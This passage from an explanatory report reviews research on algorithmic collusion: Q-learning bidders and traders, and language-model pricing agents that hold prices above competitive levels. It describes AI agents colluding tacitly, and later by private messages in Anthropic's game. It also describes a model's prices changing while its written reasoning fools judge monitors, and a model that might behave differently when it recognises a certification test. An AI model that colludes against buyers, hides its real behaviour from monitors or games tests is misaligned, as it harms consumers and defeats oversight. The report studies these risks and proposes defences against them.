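| A's bid | A's profit, first-price | A's profit, second-price |
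|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 (tie) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Under the second-price rule, every bid above 0.30 earns A the same amount, because B's bid sets the price. A therefore has no reason to bid below its full value. Under the first-price rule, A earns the most by outbidding B by the smallest possible step.

If the bidders meet once and can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, this difference hardly matters to the seller. The only Nash equilibrium of the second-price auction has both bidding 0.95. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), a later re-examination of the example, points out that in equilibrium in the first-price auction, they both bid 0.90 or both bid 0.95.

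Repeating the auction shouldn't favour low bids under the first-price rule either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) work out how patient bidders must be to sustain low bids by threatening to bid 0.95 for ever. If both bid 0.05 and share the wins, their formulas give a minimum discount factor δ of 0.49 for the first-price auction and 0.51 for the second-price auction. If the bidders take turns to win, the minimum is 0.63 for the first-price auction and 0.03 for the second-price auction. Taking turns requires so little patience in a second-price auction because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only 0.05, so its rival would gain almost nothing by breaking the arrangement.

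### What Q-learning bidders do

Banchio and Skrzypacz then let two Q-learners bid against each other and got the opposite result. Each agent kept one value estimate for each of the 19 possible bids and had no memory of earlier auctions. After each auction, it learned only whether it had won and what it earned. The discount factor δ was 0.99 and the learning rate was 0.05. The probability of a random bid started at 2.5 per cent and declined towards zero, but the agents' initial estimates were higher than any profit they could make, so they tried every bid repeatedly before settling. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run.

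In the second-price auction, the agents settled on bids of 0.95, so the seller received 0.95 per auction and each bidder earned 0.025. In the first-price auction, the seller received only 0.24 on average, with large differences between runs, and each bidder earned about 0.38. Unlike the high prices in the two-seller market, these low bids only move money from the seller to the bidders. They don't reduce the total gain, because someone always wins the slot and both bidders value it equally.

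### Why first-price bids settle low

These agents can't punish, because they don't remember what happened in the last auction. Suppose both have been bidding 0.30, which earns each 0.35 on average. A tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. B now earns nothing, so its estimate for 0.30 falls and it starts trying other bids. If B also starts bidding 0.35, they tie again and earn 0.325 each on average. A's estimate for 0.30 still reflects the time when that bid earned more, so A goes back to it. If B happens to try a lower bid at about the same time, they can soon be tied at 0.30 again.

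This resembles the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found in the prisoner's dilemma. The bids never settle completely while exploration continues. In a run of 100 million auctions with a constant exploration rate of 0.1 per cent, the first-price bidders kept moving among several low bids, while the second-price bidders mostly bid 0.95.

Bids stay high in the second-price auction because a winning bidder gains nothing by bidding less. If A jumps from 0.30 to 0.80 in a first-price auction, it earns 0.20 and later discovers that 0.35 earns much more. In a second-price auction, 0.35 and 0.80 earn A the same amount, so it may well stay at 0.80, and B then has to bid at least that much to win again.

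Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations:

- **A simpler best strategy.** Bidding high is the best strategy in a second-price auction whatever the rival does, which might make it easier to learn. But bidders also competed fully when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids that was close to the second price, although no such strategy exists there. Competition weakened gradually as the winner's own bid counted for more.
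- **Fewer profitable bids to discover.** When both bid 0.30, fewer higher bids are profitable under the first-price rule. But the results barely changed when the agents could experiment only with the bids just above and below their current one.
- **The starting point.** When both agents started at 0.40 and explored enough, second-price bids still rose to 0.95 and first-price bids stayed low.

When the researchers changed the exploration rule to favour low bids, second-price bidders also tended to end below 0.95. This supports the view that a downward pull on winning bids causes the difference.

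The first-price bidders would have earned even more if both had bid 0.05. They rarely settled on that bid because it almost never wins while the rival is still bidding at random. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, which let the bidders opt out of an auction, the bidders settled on the lowest positive bids more often.

### Telling bidders what they needed to bid

When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. An agent with this information can update all 19 of its estimates after every auction, as the synchronous sellers studied by Asker and colleagues do.

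Banchio and Skrzypacz found that first-price bids rose close to the competitive level, typically to 0.90, when bidders could see how other bids would have done. Suppose the bidders have moved from 0.30 to 0.35. Each sees that 0.30 would have lost, and lowers its estimate of what that bid earns instead of relying on an outdated success. Each also sees that 0.40 would have won outright and earned 0.60. The agents keep outbidding each other until they have little to gain from bidding higher.

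A reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, had less effect. With a reserve of 0.20, outcomes in the first-price auctions looked much like the original ones with the bids below 0.20 cut off. The reserve guarantees the seller a minimum price but doesn't make the agents compete.

The feedback works only if bidders use it in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with memory could use the same information to detect deviations and take turns winning. Seeing every payoff also doesn't guarantee low regret. Hartline notes that Q-learning without memory is related to a method called follow the leader, which always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Because that method's choices are predictable, its regret never vanishes against the worst possible sequence of payoffs.

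### Other bidding programs

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* repeats the experiment and finds that the low first-price bids also depend on the starting values of the agents' estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set high.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023, revised March 2026) varied ten features of the auction and the Q-learners at once, in 1,024 runs of up to 100,000 auctions. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Increasing the number of bidders from two to four raised revenue by 21 per cent. The conditions closest to the original experiment have two patient bidders who update only their estimate for the bid they made. For those conditions, Rawat's estimated effects add up to a first-price shortfall of about 0.02, compared with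 0.71 in the original. Agents that updated all their estimates brought in less revenue than those that updated only one, the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found.

The two experiments are not directly comparable. Half of Rawat's runs had a reserve price of 0.5, which rules out a sale at 0.24. Rawat's agents also started with almost entirely random bids and explored for 90 per cent of each run. Still, the results suggest that Q-learning produces the large gap between the formats only in certain settings.

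Rawat also tested programs closer to those that advertisers use. First-price auctions brought in less revenue than second-price auctions when the bidders were contextual bandits, which estimate the payoff of each bid from the circumstances of the auction. They brought in more when the bidders were budget-pacing programs, which raise or lower all of an advertiser's bids so that its money lasts. According to Rawat, pacing is the dominant method on the major advertising platforms. Pacing can also keep bids low in a way that looks like collusion in the data. A platform that responded by switching to second-price auctions could lose revenue.

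### A market with informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study agents that hold back their trades instead of their bids. The paper extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In every period the participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value is 1 on average. Two speculators know its actual value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when it costs less than its average value. A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to the asset's likely value.

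A speculator earns the difference between value and price on each unit it buys, but buying pushes the price up. In the baseline simulations, the investors who ignore news respond so strongly to price that each extra unit ordered raises the price by only about 0.002. The table, calculated from the model, shows the speculators' profits without noise when the asset is worth 2. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, each speculator orders 167 units, while their joint profit is highest when each orders 125.

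| A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 125 | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 167 | 125 | 1.58 | 69.4 | 52.1 |

These profits form a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means trading less on what one knows. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learners that chose among 15 order sizes, with δ set to 0.95. Each knew the asset's current value and remembered the previous period's value and price, but not its rival's order. The agents earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of settings, but the reason depended on how much the price revealed.

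### Punishment when prices reveal a deviation

If A orders 167 instead of 125, the price rises by an extra 0.08. When the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of only 0.1, a typical random order moves the price by 0.0002, so A's deviation is easy to detect. Informed traders can then use a version of the strategy Green and Porter described for cartels. They trade cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, and then aggressively for a while.

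The Q-learners arrived at a similar pattern gradually. Early on, when their rivals traded at random, large orders earned the most, so both agents learned to trade aggressively. This moved prices further and reduced the profit from large orders. Through occasional exploration, the agents then learned that smaller orders earned more in periods that followed a modest price movement. Once both traded cautiously in those periods, prices moved only modestly, which led to more such periods. After a large price movement, both still traded aggressively because that looked best to them, and this worked as a punishment.

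Dou and colleagues show that this kind of collusion requires little noise and a strong presence of investors who ignore news. Without those investors, the market maker sets the price mainly by what it infers from orders about the asset's value. Speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so even when there is little noise in absolute terms, they can't infer enough about each other's orders from the price to monitor each other.

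Profits in these markets rose with the agents' patience, δ, as they should if the agents weigh a gain now against losses later. A return to caution after a burst of aggressive trading is less informative because, as in the two-seller market, it does not prove that punishment deters deviations.

### A shared bias when noise hides a deviation

In the noisy version of the market, the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 100. A typical random order moves the price by 0.2, more than twice the effect of A's deviation. Punishment no longer works, but the agents still trade cautiously because of an error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

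The next table gives A's profit when the asset is worth 2 and B orders 125, again calculated from the model.

| A's order | Noise traders buy 200 | No noise | Noise traders sell 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 167 | 2.8 | 69.4 | 136.1 |

The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more. After a run of bad luck, A's estimate for the larger order may fall below its estimate for the smaller one. A then stops placing the larger order, except when it explores, and has little chance to correct the estimate. After a run of good luck, the estimate is too high, but A keeps placing the order and soon learns that it earns less than expected. Only the underestimates last, and they affect large orders most. Since both agents learn this way, each ends up trading less than would be best for it individually, and together they earn more.

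More noise weakens collusion based on punishment but strengthens the shared bias. The discount factor δ has little effect on the bias. Calvano and colleagues would not call the behavior that results from the bias collusion, but Dou and colleagues do, because each agent could gain in the short run by trading more, at the other's expense.

### Who pays for cautious trading

Under both mechanisms, Dou and colleagues find that higher collusive profits go with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. They measure price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' combined orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In the example above, moving from competition to full collusion widens the gap between the asset's price and its value from 0.33 to 0.50 and reduces price informativeness by 44 per cent. Anyone who relies on the price to estimate the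 asset's value therefore gets a worse estimate.

Who loses directly depends on who takes the other side of the trades. In the baseline market, that is mainly the investors who ignore news. When the asset is worth 2, full collusion raises their loss to the speculators from 111 to 125. In the noisy version, the noise traders lose about 20 per period on average whether or not the speculators collude, because collusion hardly changes how far a random order moves the price.

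Without investors who ignore news, the model is close to Kyle's original. The market maker breaks even on average, and all of the speculators' profits come from the noise traders. With two speculators, the standard formulas imply that full collusion would halve price informativeness but raise the noise traders' losses by only about 6 per cent. In this setting, the agents could collude only through a shared bias.

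### Objections to the trading study

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the paper he criticizes says that the agents have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is fair, especially for the shared bias, but it doesn't affect the finding that other investors lose money. Goldstein, interviewed by Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, instead argues that regulators who look for communication between traders will miss this behaviour, since nothing in the agents' code refers to collusion.

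Training time is a more serious problem for the study's realism. The agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade per second around the clock would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But the agents in the study trained against each other, and rival funds that train separately would not have that shared history. Q-learners that have learned to cooperate with each other in the two-seller market often fail to cooperate with new partners. A bias against large orders might survive a change of partner better, because it doesn't depend on recognising a rival's response. It would still depend on how noisy the simulation was.

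*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of trading research, raises the related concern that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same errors, which a market designed to cope with independent mistakes may not correct.

### Which changes restore competition

More information made the bidders compete, but it can help the traders collude. The bidders had no memory, so they could use the minimum winning bid only to improve their estimates. The traders remembered past prices and could respond to them. When Dou and colleagues also let them remember past orders or a longer price history, collusion through punishment became stronger. An auction house or exchange that publishes more data therefore needs to know whether the programs will use it to evaluate their own alternatives or to monitor their rivals.

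Hiding information doesn't stop agents from cooperating in the trading market. More noise makes punishment impossible, but the shared bias then leads the agents to cooperate anyway. Agents that could calculate what other orders would have earned might avoid that bias, much as the bidders did. To do this, a trader would need a good model of how its own orders move the price, and Dou and colleagues note that learning methods based on such a model are vulnerable when the model is wrong.

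Adding competitors helps in both settings. In Rawat's experiments, the number of bidders had the largest effect on revenue when bidders had no budget limits. When budgets were limited, their tightness mattered most, though extra bidders still raised revenue. More speculators meant less collusion under both mechanisms that Dou and colleagues identified. But a few more competitors may not be enough. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third bidder to the first-price auction, low bids became harder to sustain at a δ of 0.99 but returned at 0.999.

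## Language models that set prices without talking to each other

A Q-learner starts out knowing nothing about prices and learns by changing the numbers in its table. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already has a great deal of general knowledge when it starts. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and then to follow instructions. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. In all the experiments below, the weights stay the same while the model sets prices.

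The model can still change its behaviour during play, because its answer depends on the text it receives. In each period, the firm's software sends it a prompt with instructions, a table of past prices and profits, and the model's own notes from the previous period. The model returns a price and new notes. If the table shows that a recent price cut earned little, the model may return a higher price next, even though its parameters have not changed.

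A language model can set sensible prices almost immediately, which removes the main practical objection to the Q-learning experiments, their long training time. But its strategy is much harder to examine, because it has no fixed list of prices like a Q-learner's and may give different answers to the same prompt.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had done best of the several models they tested as the only seller in a market.

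Each run lasted 300 periods. The prompt gave the agent its unit cost, discouraged prices above a very high ceiling, and listed both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It did not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival was a program. Before naming a price, the agent had to explain its reasoning and write down its plans and insights, which became part of its next prompt. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

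Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The first added that the agent should explore many strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to explore "possibly risky or aggressive options" as well, and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

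Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each prompt, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.473. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, which corresponds to a price index of 0.48 and a profit index of 0.55. Agents with the first prompt charged considerably more, in some runs more than the joint-monopoly price of 1.925, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly maximum. These agents already had the information in the second prompt. When asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, they consistently said yes.

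When the two firms used different prompts, both still charged prices above the competitive level. The firm with the second prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random and when one firm had the better product.

A third prompt told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder to sustain, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as with the second prompt. This is weak evidence against the theory because the prompt doesn't set a discount factor, and even a seller patient enough to sustain the monopoly price, with a δ of 0.99, prefers to be paid sooner.

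In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, so the sellers were still not competitive after two years of progress in language models. Fish and colleagues also report similar results in first-price auctions, where Banchio and Skrzypacz had found that Q-learners keep their bids low.

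### Dividing a market

Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 chose how much of two goods to produce. In this setup, called a Cournot market, the price of each good falls as the firms' total output of it rises. Each firm had a lower production cost for one of the goods. Without communicating, each withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply.

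Dividing the markets can raise both firms' profits. Suppose two firms can each make two goods, and each has a cost advantage in one of them. The price of each good is 100 minus the total quantity, and a unit costs 40 to make for the firm with the advantage and 50 for the other. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, the low-cost firm makes about 23 units of a good and its rival about 13, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 722 from both goods together. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, it sells 30 units at 70 and earns 900. Buyers lose about 222 of surplus on each good, while the firms together gain about 178. But either firm could earn another 100 by selling 10 units in its rival's market, so the division is a form of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

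This kind of division can also arise without collusion. In the example, the high-cost firm would stop making the good even under competition if its unit cost were 70 or more. Showing collusion therefore requires evidence about output and prices as well as about which firm makes what.

### Four sellers and four models

Rival firms may buy pricing tools built on different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this case with four models in a four-firm version of the same logit market: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or set to the lowest available level, so the results may not apply to their stronger models.

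With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price 2.05. The prompt was a shortened version of the first prompt used by Fish and colleagues, and each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Lee tested 11 combinations of models: four in which all firms used the same model, six in which two firms used one model and two used another, and one with all four models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods.

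The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods. The third column is the average profit index of the mixture's models in their single-model markets. The consumer-surplus index runs from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of single-model markets | Price | Settled runs out of 20 | Consumer-surplus index |
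|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
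| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. The Claude markets usually settled on one price within 15 periods. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after the sellers undercut each other a cent at a time, and the other half settled at higher prices.

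In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that many buyers left the market. The four sellers together earned 0.26 per period, compared with 0.33 under competition, and consumer surplus was 0.29 instead of 1.02. Sellers can therefore harm buyers even when they fail to cooperate.

Some Gemini markets went wrong in a similar way. In four of them, the price settled well above the monopoly level, in some cases at 3.00, where every Gemini seller had started. (Lee puts all four at 3.00, but profits at that price are too low to fit the reported average and median.)

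### Why mixing models does not by itself lower prices

Mixing models did not clearly reduce profits, although one might expect different models to have more trouble predicting each other and therefore coordinating. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets that combined Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek were more profitable than expected from the single-model results, and markets that combined Claude with DeepSeek or GPT were less profitable.

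Lee attributes this to each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers always at 2.50. In the first 30 periods, both lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts by a rival. After that they rarely changed their prices, and only about one new undercut in five led them to cut in the next period. Prices in a market with Gemini therefore start higher and tend to settle higher. Claude starts lower, and DeepSeek undercuts more readily, which pulls the price down further before it settles.

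In the market with all four models, three sellers set lower opening prices than Gemini on average, and GPT kept changing its price. Prices ended near the competitive level in half of the runs, and buyers kept almost all of the surplus they would have had under competition. This is the best evidence that a variety of models can help buyers. But on Lee's main test, none of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets is significant after correcting for the seven tests, and the difference for the market pairing Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs.

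The slow reaction to late undercuts also makes punishment an unlikely explanation for the high prices. If three firms hold the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period by cutting its price to 1.50. Punishment could deter this only if the others responded, but the settled Gemini and Claude sellers usually ignored small undercuts. They may react more strongly to large ones, which Lee did not test. Prices seem to stay high mainly because the agents stop trying lower ones.

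### Why the price leader earns least

When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller's margin is 7 per cent smaller, but it sells about 27 per cent more units. DeepSeek sellers earned about 0.19 each per period and Gemini sellers 0.15. Both earned much more than the competitive profit of 0.08, so keeping the price high was still worthwhile for Gemini.

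The same thing happened, on a smaller scale, when Gemini shared a market with Claude. The two usually charged the same price, but in the six runs where their profits differed, Claude always earned more. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When all four models shared a market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini was still third.

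Economists have long described this pattern in markets with a price leader, which holds the price up and loses sales to followers that charge slightly less. The leader could normally match their prices, but Gemini usually did not once it had settled, so the followers kept their advantage. Lee points out that this creates a difficulty for regulators, because the firm that led prices up is the one that gained least, and the firm that gained most may never have raised its price.

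### When rivals use the same model

Two shops that use the same pricing model may arrive at the same price without reacting to each other. For a given prompt, a model tends to suggest some prices more often than others. If it tends to suggest high prices, every seller that uses it with a similar prompt will tend to charge high prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore questions whether firms that delegate pricing to the same model, or to models trained on similar data, decide independently.

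In Lee's study, for example, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Rivals could also end up with the same prompt. Fish and colleagues note that users have already published pricing assistants in OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT.

A shared starting price does not have to last, because each seller soon sees how its price performs. The effect could last longer if the model's developer retrained it on the sellers' results. In the market where two firms choose between prices of 1.473 and 1.925, if the model always gives both firms the same recommendation, each earns 0.337 at the high price and 0.223 at the low one. Retraining will therefore favour the high price, even though either firm would have earned 0.368 by undercutting alone. The recommendations don't have to match every time. If half of them are high,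 retraining still favours the high price as long as a firm's rival is at least 37 percentage points more likely to get a high recommendation when the firm gets a high one than when it gets a low one.

The firms in Baek and colleagues' study made a similar mistake by leaving their rivals out of their demand models, but here the developer would make it for every customer at once. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by keeping their prompts out of the models' training data, but they leave open how serious the risk is in practice.

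The evidence so far does not suggest that sellers need to share a model to collude. Lee's most profitable market combined Gemini and Claude, while four sellers using the same DeepSeek model stayed fairly close to competition. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. But different companies' models may have learned similar habits from similar text, so a regulator could not assume that sellers using models from different companies set prices independently.

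### Telling the model not to collude

A firm might try to avoid the problem by forbidding collusion in the prompt. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tests this in the two-firm market, mainly with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The agents' price history began close to the competitive price, and each result averages 20 runs of 300 periods.

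| Instruction | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit; behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

The instruction to avoid collusion lowered profits but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, so both the firms and their customers were worse off. Fines imposed by another copy of the model, acting as a warden, made little difference.

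The position paper concludes that reasoning models are predisposed to collude, but its main experiments are weak support for such a general claim. The small model priced badly under many instructions. For example, it charged 2.83, far above the monopoly price, when the prompt described the task as an abstract mathematical problem. Its price of 1.90 after being told to avoid collusion may therefore be another error. The paper says the extra text in the prompt confused the model, and reports that similar instructions worked better with the more capable GPT-5.4. It also treats any profit above the competitive level as evidence of collusion, although sellers can reach such profits without punishing or even observing each other.

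Asking a model whether it will collude is no more reliable than giving it instructions. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered no. A seller could accept this answer in good faith and still end up with prices above the competitive level.

### What the written plans reveal

The agents' notes seem to explain each price in plain language, which no Q-learner can do. Fish and colleagues searched about 88,000 sentences from their GPT-4 agents' plans for mentions of a price war. They found only 239, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. The first prompt, which led to higher prices, produced about 60 per cent of them.

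To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to an early period of a finished run and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also deleted its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. Over 3,024 such changes, the next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the second prompt and 0.020 for those with the first. Fish and colleagues take this to suggest that agents with the first prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even if they seldom wrote about them.

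The latest version of the paper acknowledges that the deleted insights may have contributed to this effect. A second test helps separate the effect of the deletion from that of the inserted sentence. When the researchers made the same deletion but inserted a sentence about undercutting, the next price fell by 0.038. The difference of 0.077 between the tests must come from the inserted sentences, since the deletion was the same in both. What an agent writes in its plan can therefore influence its next price.

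But an agent can avoid price wars even when it faces no real threat of one. Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the agents' actual prices and found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival lowered its own. With the first prompt, a cut of 0.10 by the rival was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and about half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the period after. With the second prompt, the agent's cut in the next period was only about 0.002.

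Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but the pattern is too weak to explain near-monopoly profits. Their estimates for the first prompt imply that an agent would eventually match only about a fifth of a rival's permanent price cut. Under the demand formula, even a patient rival would then gain by undercutting any shared price above about 1.56. The estimates average over all price changes, so the agents may punish large cuts more severely. Each agent could also be keeping its price high because it expects a punishment that its rival would not carry out.

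Comparing models gives even less reason to treat the notes as explanations. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of their notes and Claude agents in 4 per cent. Yet when each model played against copies of itself, Claude agents held their prices much higher. DeepSeek agents described their final price as tacit collusion even when it was close to the competitive level. Lee therefore treats the notes as descriptions, not as evidence of why prices were high.

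*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* provides more direct evidence that a model's prices can diverge from its written reasoning. The researchers identified moments in earlier games after which expected profits rose or fell most sharply. They used the difference in the model's internal activity at these moments to calculate a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to or subtract from that activity while the model was writing. Depending on its strength and sign, the vector moved the profit index anywhere from 0.01 to 0.78.

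A language model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout, and seven different models used as judges also failed to detect the change. A model's reasoning can therefore look the same while its prices change dramatically. The researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Without such interference, the reasoning may be more closely related to the price.

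The two sets of results are compatible. Text in the prompt can change a price, as Fish and colleagues found, while other influences on the price leave no trace in the text. An agent writing that it fears retaliation is therefore weak evidence that punishment keeps prices high. A better test would be to force one agent to cut its price and observe how its rival responds, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners. Language models suit this test because researchers can restart a game from the same history as often as they like.

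### Certifying models before they set prices

Since neither the prompt nor the reasoning is a reliable guide, the ICML position paper proposes requiring reasoning models to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions in markets. The test would measure the prices and profits an agent reaches against copies of itself and a range of competitive and collusive rivals. Its scenarios would stay off the public internet and change often, so developers could not train models to pass it. A certificate would apply only to a fixed prompt, and any later change to the prompt or the model would void it.

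One objection is that certification would hold programs to a stricter standard than human sellers, whom the law usually allows to watch each other's prices and respond. The position paper argues in reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard for people to sustain and for courts to identify, and that programs remove the first difficulty. The strength of this argument depends on how well language models sustain high prices outside simple simulations, in markets where demand changes and new rivals appear.

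Several of the proposed rules address problems that the experiments revealed. A small change in the prompt's wording moved GPT-4 from moderately high prices to near-monopoly profits, so a certificate that allowed any prompt would mean little. A test based on profits alone would have passed Lee's GPT sellers, which charged more than a monopolist and still earned less than competitive firms, so the proposal also requires prices close to the competitive level. Choosing which rivals to test a model against is harder, because Lee had 11 different markets to test with only four models, and Lee expects the ranking of the models to go out of date as companies replace them.

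A model might also recognise the test and behave differently during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during tests. The position paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, since the written reasoning may not reveal it. Steering might also correct a model so that it passes the test. At its strongest competitive setting, the steering vector lowered the average price to 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.473. The method also worked with three sellers and with larger models from another family. But firms could remove the correction as easily as they applied it, so a regulator would have to make sure they kept it in place after the test.

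## Language-model agents that can send each other messages

In the pricing experiments so far, sellers could communicate only through their prices. Many language-model agents can also write to each other, because the software they use to order stock or answer customers often includes email or chat. These agents can propose a price, agree on it, and threaten anyone who charges less.

### What messages can and can't do

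Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it has no direct effect on payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, cheap talk shouldn't matter, because a player who promises to cooperate still does better by defecting. But repeated games can have a huge number of equilibria, according to the folk theorem, and players who can talk can choose one at the start instead of finding one by trial and error. They can also tell each other how they would respond to a price cut, so they don't have to learn this by cutting prices.

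Talking doesn't make undercutting any less profitable, though. Suppose n sellers with equal costs offer the same product, buyers always choose the cheapest, and sellers with the same price share the sales. Let π be the total profit per period at the agreed price, so that each seller earns π/n. A seller that undercuts by a tiny amount earns almost all of π for one period. If the others then sell at cost for ever, nobody earns anything afterwards, and the condition for a trigger strategy becomes

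δ ≥ (π − π/n) / (π − 0) = 1 − 1/n.

An agreement becomes harder to keep as the number of sellers grows, whether or not they can talk. Two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 to keep one, three need about 0.67, and eight need 0.875.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market with three to eight agents. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out to the others that they all paid 10 for their goods and that a price war would only destroy their margins. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

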